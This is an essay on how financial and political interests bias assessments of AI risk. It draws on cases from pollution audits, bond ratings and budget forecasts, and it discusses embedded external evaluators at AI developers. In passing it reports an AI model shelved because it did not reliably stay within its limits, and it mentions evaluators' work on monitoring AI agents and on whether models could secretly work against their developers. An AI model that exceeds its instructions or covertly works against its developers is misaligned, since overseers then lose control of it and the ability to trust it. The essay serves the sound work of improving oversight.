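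The choice of outsiders also makes a large difference. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, most of whom had no career in AI, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, called extinction "far from an expert consensus". That is compatible with Alexander's survey, since a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance still thinks it unlikely.

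Alexander also describes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, as never having been affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023. He is better evidence as a former insider who gave up his job to warn about AI.

The second point is stronger. Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion of the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. Just over a decade ago, when there was very little to sell, the Irish writer Mark O'Connell spent months listening to people who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) says he "didn't buy it".

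An early statement can show that a belief came before the interest, but the interest may still have affected what was said later, because even a founder with a sincere fear chooses when to mention it, how loudly, and to whom. Amodei has also said that safety helps Anthropic commercially, and a company in that position gains when its customers worry about safety. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he says Anthropic's success follows from its attempt to build safe AI, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand.

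The dates of the recent warnings don't settle the question either. Anthropic had reportedly hired lawyers to prepare for a share offering by December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. The loudest warnings came that September, just before the public filing but also two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which would have alarmed researchers even if no company had been selling shares. Amodei had already been accused of exaggerating when Anthropic was worth $183 billion. He replied in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that people could verify some of his claims now, while others would depend on the future.

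Alexander's third point is harder to judge, because companies do sometimes adopt foolish strategies. He is right that the warnings can hurt the companies. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, doesn't believe AI will exterminate humanity, but he thinks the idea may help the movement against the technology companies. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (Lovely, 2026) treats the existential risks as real and calls for taking on the industry's power. Companies using the warnings as marketing would not want that response. Still, a message that angers the public can please investors, and the companies may not foresee which effect will be larger.

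Serazio's own research provides some evidence against his theory. He studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found themes such as efficiency and helping entrepreneurs, so the companies seem to be selling convenience. But advertisements are aimed at customers, and his argument may hold better for investors.

Alexander has answered people who allege a deliberate plot. Serazio and Seymour's argument doesn't depend on a plot, since a sincere warning can raise a share price. But a true warning would raise it just as much as a false one, so their argument is not evidence about how large the danger is.

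You can find interests just as easily among people who dismiss the danger. Ng's businesses teach people to use AI. Jensen Huang, who called the warnings "made up", runs Nvidia, which sells the chips. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Alexander also has a stake because he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI might wipe out humanity. If a motive were enough to discredit a claim, we would have to dismiss almost everyone's claims.

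Some critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Philip Ball, who made this complaint in Prospect, lists job losses, stolen intellectual property and the industry's growing power. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments measured how members of the public felt after reading, so they don't show how legislators divide their time.

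### Pressure to report less danger

The argument about marketing has drawn attention away from the opposite pressure, for which there is more direct evidence.

When a safety finding delays a release, the developer loses sales while many of its bills stay the same. Mills reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing and equipment, sometimes with minimum payments regardless of demand, even though its customers can cut their use quickly. If a rival releases first, some of those customers may leave permanently. A manager can lead testers to find less without ordering them to, by fixing the release date before the tests begin.

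Listing a general hazard in a prospectus protects a company from lawsuits by its shareholders, but a memo recording that a particular model is probably dangerous could help that model's victims in court. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. A company with that much exposure to liability has a reason to describe the dangers of AI in general fully while being guarded about those of its own next model.

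According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also acknowledged that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release requires judgment, and that it might fail to identify abilities it should restrict. A release date can influence such judgments without anyone noticing.

Four episodes at OpenAI give a better idea of how the pressure works, although they differ in how much they prove.

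The clearest example is a contract that OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign, promising not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left in 2024, although Alexander says it could have cost him $2 million. Nobody can know how many warnings the contract prevented. It put the unequal penalty in writing, because employees could lose shares for saying that the company was dangerous but not for saying that it was safe. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

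In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true of routine tests, but it is less convincing for elicitation, where testers need time to find better ways of using a model. The article doesn't show that the shorter tests missed anything.

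The same month, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The company said some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had launched anyway because its measurements and a trial with users looked good. Companies rarely admit to overruling uneasy assessors. OpenAI's mistake may have been to trust numbers over impressions, as managers do in every industry, but those numbers included whether users liked the product.

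*WIRED* reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company, wrote in a parting message that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI said it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of the work. Outsiders can't judge how alarming the unpublished research was unless someone publishes it.

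If Seymour is right that companies advertise distant catastrophes to hide nearer ones, we would expect them to talk about extinction and keep quiet about jobs. OpenAI's former staff describe roughly that. Amodei doesn't fit the pattern, because he has said publicly that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

### Acts that cost money

An act that costs a company money is better evidence of its beliefs than a statement is, because people who don't believe in a danger are less willing to pay to avoid it. To see how much better, suppose you start by thinking a company's leaders are as likely to believe their warnings as not.

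| What the company does (invented) | Chance if they believe it | Chance if they don't | Your new estimate that they believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Shelves a finished model | 60% | 20% | 75% |

A company's warning about AI risk is only weak evidence that the company believes it, because warnings are useful to sincere and cynical companies alike. Shelving a model is stronger evidence, but not proof, because a cynical company might have other reasons to do it.

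OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company cancelled the model's October release after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its limits. OpenAI gave up sales, but an AI agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and another break-in so soon after Hugging Face might have cost far more than the delay. AISI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December, so OpenAI may have lost months rather than a whole line of business. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI took one specific fault seriously, but weak evidence of what its leaders think about extinction.

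Individuals have made larger sacrifices relative to their means. Alexander says that Coxon, like Kokotajlo, probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. It would be unreasonable to claim that these men were promoting the companies they left. Their resignations show that they were sincere, but they could still be wrong, and thousands of colleagues with access to similar information stayed.

Anthropic moved the other way in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. The company can defend this on safety grounds, since a pause by one developer achieves little if a less careful one takes its place. But that argument was already available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and pausing would have cost it much less.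 Its rivals have since become stronger, which does weaken the case for pausing alone, but the cost of keeping the promise also seems to have mattered.

Mowshowitz noticed the same attitude in the share filing, where Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company but treated slowing development as a matter for the whole industry. This is evidence about what Anthropic will give up for safety, but it doesn't show that the company has lowered its estimate of the danger, because its leaders' public warnings grew stronger in the same year.

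### Budgets and ministers

Public bodies and charities don't sell AI models, but their funding can still depend on what they find. If a government safety institute reported for several years that there was little to worry about, the finance ministry would have a good reason to close it. A charity that raises money to prevent an AI catastrophe would find it awkward to tell its donors that one is very unlikely. The Air Force had a similar incentive when it estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

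A minister who has promised that AI will bring investment and jobs creates the opposite incentive. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security. That June the US Commerce Department turned its safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026, as NDTV Profit reported, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", so the Center's staff work for a president who has publicly rejected a conclusion they might reach.

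None of this shows that either institute has changed a finding. The American center reported in September 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The conclusion suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI, and it may also have been right. To show that politics altered a result, someone would need an edited draft, a withdrawn report or a witness. The public evidence of budget bias at AI institutes is circumstantial, consisting of plausible motives and some convenient results.

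AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break its Zero Energy test, and one did. This is slight evidence against the simplest version of the theory, because an institute that exaggerated danger to protect its budget should have overestimated what models could do. One prediction can't settle the matter, particularly since having a test that nobody can beat is also good for an institute's reputation.

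It is similarly hard to tell how the interests of research charities affect estimates. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent heavily on reducing AI risk and has helped to fund the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute still published the superforecasters' very low estimate of extinction risk, so a worried funder didn't dictate the answers, though it may influence which questions are asked. If donors pay for surveys about extinction and nobody pays for surveys about faulty software wrongly refusing people welfare, the public will have several estimates of the first danger and none of the second, even if every forecaster is honest.

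Critics also have financial interests. Scholars who study AI's present harms compete with extinction researchers for grants and attention, and writers with paying subscribers need something to criticize. Here too, there is no record of these motives altering anyone's work.

### Checks a reader can run

The first thing to check is the direction of the assessor's past errors. An honest forecaster's errors should be sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If an assessor is equally likely to err in either direction, nine or more of her ten errors will be too high only about 1% of the time. When her estimates are probabilities, their sum is the number of events she expected, which can be compared with the number that happened. An assessor who gave 20 separate dangers a 30% chance each expected about six of them to happen. If only one did, she was probably exaggerating, unless her warnings led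 people to prevent the others.

Errors mostly in one direction can also have an innocent explanation, because one wrong assumption can push ten related forecasts the same way. AI experts have mostly underestimated results on benchmarks and overestimated them in the laboratory trial with novices. That pattern looks more like a misunderstanding of the technology than self-interest.

The reader can next check what the assessor said before the interest arose, for example before she joined the company, before it began to prepare a share offering or before she first applied for a grant. A view that she held before then and hasn't changed since is less likely to be a product of the interest. If her estimate has changed, the reader can look for new evidence that arrived at the same time. A developer that lowers its estimate of a model's danger after six weeks of better tests can cite those tests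 as its reason, but it has no such reason if it lowers the estimate in the week before release on the same tests as before.

Comparing insiders' estimates with outsiders' is useful only if both groups answered the same question. Coxon put the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of the decade at about 10%, according to O'Connell. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 1% chance, assuming rapid progress, of a less extreme event, a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030. A tenfold gap like this could come from what Coxon had seen inside the company or from the kind of person who chooses to work there. Former employees can help distinguish these explanations, because they have seen some of the same evidence and no longer depend on the salary. Many still own shares, however, so it helps to ask about those.

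A reader can sometimes learn more from what the assessor left untested than from the results. The reader can look up the developer's own threshold and check whether any test in the report could have shown that the model had crossed it. Other useful details are how many days the testers had, whether they tested the version the company released, and whether they could switch off its safeguards. A missing test may only mean that the testers ran out of money, but it is more suspicious if the company ran the same test on its previous model and has stopped reporting the result.

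The last check is to work out who gains if the estimate is too high and who gains if it is too low. The same check applies to the estimate's critics. A developer that says its new model falls just below the threshold for costly safeguards gains if the estimate is too low, so the elicitation and any scores near the threshold need the closest scrutiny. If the developer says a rival's free model is too dangerous to publish, it gains if the estimate is too high, so the main question is whether the estimate compares the model with what people could already do without it. An estimate that would cost its author money if people believed it needs less of this scrutiny, though it can be just as wrong.

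## Arrangements that have made assessors more honest in other fields

Some fields have tried to prevent biased assessments by changing who chooses the assessor, who pays, who rechecks the work and who publishes the result. The strongest evidence on whether this works comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat is one of India's fastest-growing industrial states and has three of the country's five most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court ordered the factories most likely to pollute to submit yearly environmental audits. Most of the smaller factories chose and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured what came out of the chimneys and drains, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

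The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

These safeguards failed. Plants paid an average of about $500 for an audit, and some paid as little as $200. Taking and analysing the samples properly cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have been doing all the work. Some of the most respected auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

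Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested new audit rules with the regulator's help. They studied all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to the new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Old system | New system |
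|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $500 on average | A common pool, about $900 |
| Who rechecked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From 2010, $1,050 for the more accurate half of auditors and $700 or $800 for the others |

The colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and took the same samples at the same places. Near the end of the experiment, they also rechecked some plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports under each system with what was really coming out of the plants.

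Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and other particles, but the rechecks found that 59% broke it. Auditors reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of plants, while the rechecks found only 19% there. A reading just below the limit keeps the client out of trouble without looking suspiciously good, and inventing a reading costs less than taking one.

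Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as within legal limits, but only 56% were within limits in the rechecks. The difference, 29% of readings, was false compliance. Under the new system the figures were 67% and 62%, so false compliance fell by about 80%, but particle readings still bunched below the limit more than they should have.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The researchers found no clear change in air pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose.

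The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator found a plant exceeding a limit more than tenfold, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over. Part of the measured effect also came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. The effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

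### Why the trial can't show which change mattered

The researchers applied every part of the new system to each plant assigned to it, because they had too few plants to test the parts separately. Auditors may have become more honest because plants could no longer dismiss them, because the fee covered the work, or because somebody might check their reports. The parts may also depend on one another. A plant could undermine the fixed fee by secretly paying the auditor extra, and rechecks would have less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

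The higher fee probably wasn't enough by itself to make auditors honest. Properly auditing a plant cost about $520 more than faking the results, but the new fee was only about $420 higher than the old one, so an average auditor who didn't fear rechecks would have made more money by continuing to fake.

The bonus for accuracy seems to have helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new system drifted down during 2009, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began in 2010. Reported pollution at the other plants did not jump. This evidence is weaker than the main results because every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

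In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. They reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from honest firms joining the new system.

A second experiment suggests that extra checking may achieve little unless a penalty follows closely. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report to its funder, describes raising government inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought this was because any punishment was still several steps away.

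Each year about 30% of the plants under the new rules filed no audit, often without punishment, so even honest auditors could not have informed the regulator about those plants. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### Choosing and rechecking the people who assess AI

Gujarat's original safeguards of degrees, certificates and compulsory rotation for auditors did not produce honest reports while the plant could still choose its auditor and pay for the answer it wanted. An official list of approved AI evaluators would probably do little for the same reason.

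Random assignment is harder to copy in AI because only a few companies build the most capable models and few organisations can test them for dangerous biological or hacking abilities. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. If only three evaluators can do a job, each will know that it will soon meet the same developer again. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a new system works. For financial auditors, who must learn a client's books, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

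Each assessor has more reputation to lose in a small market. But Duflo and colleagues doubt that this is enough to keep assessors honest without oversight, because American credit-rating and accounting firms had few competitors and still produced unreliable reports.

Random rechecks are also less effective when there are so few assessments. If officials recheck one assessment in five, someone who fakes ten has about an 11% chance of escaping every recheck (0.8<sup>10</sup>), but someone who fakes three has a 51% chance. It would make sense to recheck all of the few assessments that decide whether a company releases a powerful model.

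The measurement is the hardest part to copy for AI. Two teams that sample the same chimney in the same month with the same equipment should get similar results, but two honest teams can get very different results from the same AI model, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo when one team had better software. If a regulator paid evaluators for agreeing with a recheck, the evaluators would learn to run the most conventional tests and might stop looking for the unusual methods that bring out a model's full ability.

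A recheck of an AI assessment should therefore begin with questions that have definite answers. A second team can confirm that the evaluators ran the tests they reported, on the right version of the model, and can search the records for cheating that the evaluators missed. It can then try to get a higher score from the model than the first team did. A higher score would show that the first team's upper bound was too low, though not that the team was dishonest. A rival panel such as Team B, by contrast, reinterprets the evidence without checking whether it was collected properly.

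The need for secrecy makes rechecking harder for AI than it was in Gujarat. An engineering student can carry a sample of waste water across town without much risk, but a rechecker may need an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. Each additional team with that access makes a leak more likely, so some rechecks may have to take place on the developer's premises, where the developer could see what the recheckers were trying.

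### Who pays: bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. A company with a better rating can borrow more cheaply. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the 1970s the companies that issue the bonds have usually paid for them.

The two largest American rating agencies began charging issuers instead of investors at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to compare the ratings that both agencies gave to the same corporate bonds.

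For bonds issued from 1971 until S&P began charging issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After that, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's on average. A stronger economy can't easily explain this, because it should have raised both agencies' ratings of the same bond.

Jiang and colleagues estimated that ratings rose by about 20% of a category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. This bias is modest compared with the invented readings in Gujarat.

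S&P's higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying, and the study uses Moody's as a benchmark without showing that Moody's was right. But S&P's ratings rose only where the temptation to raise them was greatest, for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more reason to want a better rating. A general correction of harsh ratings probably wouldn't have followed that pattern.

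Having investors pay for ratings doesn't fully remove bias either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that people who rate companies for investors tend to favor what suits the client's own position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to notice it.

How an agency is organised may also matter. Duflo and colleagues mention a study that compared two teams at one rating agency, one close to the business of selling ratings and one that monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately, and where the two teams disagreed, the size of the gap helped predict later downgrades.

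A developer that hires its own evaluator is in the same position as a bond issuer, so we should expect similar pressure, especially on an evaluator that hopes for more work. Funding the evaluator from another source would remove that pressure, but charities and ministries have interests of their own, and an insurer that covers AI disasters may prefer alarming results. Whoever pays, the fee should be the same whatever the evaluator finds. Paying in advance also helps, and a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required this for their ratings.

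The bond study would be difficult to repeat for AI. Moody's and S&P rated the same bonds on comparable scales, and enough borrowers default to show over time whose ratings were better. Two AI evaluators rarely publish verdicts on whether the same model has crossed the same threshold, and there have been too few serious accidents to check their verdicts against. A biased AI evaluator could therefore go undetected for longer than a biased rating agency. One partial remedy is to have two evaluators with different funders assess the same model and to publish both verdicts.

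### Governments that forecast their own success

Finance ministries often forecast the results of their own policies. A government that forecasts strong growth can promise lower taxes and higher spending without admitting that it will have to borrow more. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared the official forecasts of 33 countries with what happened.

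| Years ahead | Average overestimate of the budget balance | Average overestimate of economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% of national output | 0.4 percentage points |
| Two | 0.8% | 1.1 points |
| Three | 1.5% | 1.8 points |

Honest forecasters also make larger errors at longer range, but their errors should roughly cancel out, and these did not. American and British budget forecasts made three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3% of national output. The actual deficits were about that size, so on average both governments predicted that their deficits would disappear. Forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic, so optimism isn't inevitable.

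Governments were most optimistic when the future was hardest to predict. Their bias grew when the economy was well above or below its trend, because officials treated booms as permanent and slumps as temporary. Frankel suggests that uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. If so, AI assessors have more room for it than finance ministries do, because AI is harder to predict than the economy.

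Rules against overspending made the forecasts worse. Countries that used the euro had to keep their deficits below 3% of national output, and during booms their forecasts were even more optimistic than those of other countries. Frankel concludes that political leaders met the target by changing their forecasts instead of their policies.

Gujarat's auditors reported many pollution readings just under the legal limit. Capability thresholds could have the same effect on verdicts about AI models, because a verdict just below the threshold spares the developer expensive safeguards. Regulators could look for a similar cluster, but they would need verdicts from several developers over several years to distinguish a pattern from chance.

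### Do independent forecasters help?

Chile is the most encouraging case. Frankel reports that, from 2000, Chile had panels of independent experts estimate the long-run trends that determine whether a deficit is temporary. Its official forecasts were not too optimistic, even in booms, and it saved much of what it earned from high copper prices between 2003 and 2008. But Chile is only one country, and some of Frankel's data for it go back to 1977, so part of its good record predates the panels.

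Many countries have since created fiscal councils, independent bodies that make or check budget forecasts. In *Independent Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) counted 39, two thirds of which had started work since 2007. According to SUERF's *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, every EU member except Poland has a council that produces the growth forecast or judges how realistic the government's forecast is.

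Beetsma and colleagues found that countries with a fiscal council had more accurate forecasts and "possibly less optimistic" ones. They call this evidence tentative. Most of the councils were new, and a government willing to create one may already be more careful than others. The researchers tried to account for this, but no country was assigned a council at random.

In some places an independent body wasn't enough, because decision-makers were still free to use a worse forecast. The United States has had the Congressional Budget Office since 1974, and research that Frankel cites found it more accurate than the White House's own budget office, but the White House continued to publish its own forecasts. Its 2001 forecast of nearly $5 trillion in surpluses over ten years helped persuade Congress to cut taxes, and the outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size.

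In 2010 Britain gave responsibility for its official economic forecasts to a new independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility. Its independence removed a political reason for optimism, but for years the Office still overestimated how quickly productivity would recover.

Outsiders can also absorb the government's bias through its data. *Fiscal forecast errors*, a study of 15 European countries between 1999 and 2007, found some political distortion in budget projections by international organisations. Its explanation is that governments know things about their own finances that outsiders don't. An outside forecaster can't tell how much of an optimistic official figure reflects this private knowledge, so she moves her own forecast toward it.

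This problem is likely to be worse in AI. A developer knows how it trained a model, what its own tests found and what it will release next. An outside evaluator with two weeks' access may reasonably assume that the developer's more reassuring view is based on something she hasn't seen. She should therefore record her own estimate before she reads the developer's, and then explain any change she makes to it.

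Publication can be more useful than the right to make the final decision. Some governments must either accept their fiscal council's view or explain publicly why they disagree. An AI developer could do the same with its evaluator's findings, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Beetsma and colleagues say it is unclear how much this requirement influences governments. Some newer councils also lack money and staff, and a council with three economists can't check much, even if it is free to publish.

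Budget forecasts are much easier to check than estimates of AI risk because the true figures arrive every year. Frankel could measure the bias because he had hundreds of forecasts and results. AI evaluators could start building a similar record by publishing how well their past upper bounds held up.

### Keeping assessment apart from management

In the early 1980s, critics of American health and safety agencies complained that officials first decided what to regulate and then adjusted the science to fit. Congress asked for a study of whether a separate body should assess risks instead of the agencies. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*.

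The report divided chemical risk assessment into four steps. Assessors find out whether the chemical can cause a particular harm, how the harm increases with the dose, and how much of the chemical people are exposed to. They then combine the answers into a statement of the risk and its uncertainty. Deciding what to do about the risk is risk management, which also takes account of cost, law and politics.

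The Council wanted agencies to keep assessment clearly distinct from management, and to write the assessment down before they chose a policy. It also pointed out that assessors have to make many choices that the science can't settle, such as how to convert a dose for a mouse into a dose for a person. It recommended common guidelines for these choices, so that nobody could make them differently for each chemical to get the result they wanted.

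The Council advised against moving assessors into a separate organisation because it thought they needed to talk to the people who would use their work. People often misremember the report as calling for a strict separation between scientists and officials.

Where agencies did keep the two apart, they faced a new problem, which was that assessments could leave out what regulators needed to make a decision. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to ban a solvent, require better ventilation or let factories switch to a substitute. If the assessors spend five years refining their estimate of the solvent's cancer risk, they may produce excellent science, but the regulator still can't choose because they haven't studied ventilation or the substitute.

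The Council itself took up this criticism. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), it argued that the decision an assessment is meant to inform should shape it from the start, and that the people affected should help decide what it covers. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), it complained that major assessments were taking too long. The Environmental Protection Agency had been working on trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, since the 1980s. The Council proposed that officials help set the questions by first listing the options they were considering. Assessors would then estimate the risk under each option, and officials would have no say in those estimates.

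This seems right for AI too. A developer's managers could ask assessors to estimate the expected harm from releasing a model to everyone, releasing it only to vetted customers, and waiting three months for better safeguards. They could not choose between these options just from a finding that the model has "high" biological capability. Once the managers have written their questions into the commission, they should not see draft results, because they could press the assessors to soften them.

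Other parts of the American system would be harder to transfer. Toxicologists had standard animal tests and agreed on roughly what an assessment should contain, while AI assessors are still arguing about both. A chemical also stays the same while people study it, but a developer may update its model several times during a long assessment, so assessors need to say in advance which changes would make them start again. Inside a small company, the few people who understand a model well enough to assess it may be the ones who built it and want it released.

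## Setting up independent assessment of AI developers

An outside assessor depends on the developer even though she has no model of her own to release. She needs its permission to study an unreleased model, and usually its consent to publish what she finds. Whoever sets up the assessment has to settle who pays her, who picks her, what she may see, who controls what she publishes, and what happens if her findings are unfavorable. In December 2026 the leading AI companies still decided most of this for themselves, under promises they had made that autumn.

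### The promises of September 2026

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. People who only test a model learn little about how the company trained it or how closely staff monitor it. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, can investigate both.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in all the leading AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised the evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. OpenAI's chief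 executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, giving evaluators "employee-like access".

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Avani Desai objected in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such assessments, so stricter rules might bring it business. But she is right about the gap, since a company could keep its promise by hiring the firm that helped design its safety controls.

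Some auditors doubt that embedding is a good idea. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, a technology law scholar, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

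Embedded assessors may befriend the company's staff, but that risk seems worth taking, because an assessor who can't interview staff has to rely on the documents the company thinks to give her. Evaluators can reduce the risk by replacing embedded assessors every year or so and having colleagues who have never visited the company review the conclusions.

### What Anthropic agreed to

In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to its own risk assessors' access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's reports and can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged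 material and details of a model's architecture. METR can then tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. If Anthropic approved only the reassuring reports from this tier, the published reports could give a misleading picture even if each one was completely honest. Readers need a list of all the reviews that evaluators began, including unpublished ones.

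Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. In the United States, a senior examiner must also wait a year after leaving the regulator before taking a job at a bank she examined. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found the new arrangement far from the independence standards for bank examiners, because METR's access depends on company policy.

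Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator was much stranger. Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture directly for the work. The two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture may do the work well, but a harsh report could cost it much more than the assessment fee.

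### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI had already tried a small version of embedding. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to study its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

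On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will study.

| Assessor | Subject | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff the team may speak to |
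| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

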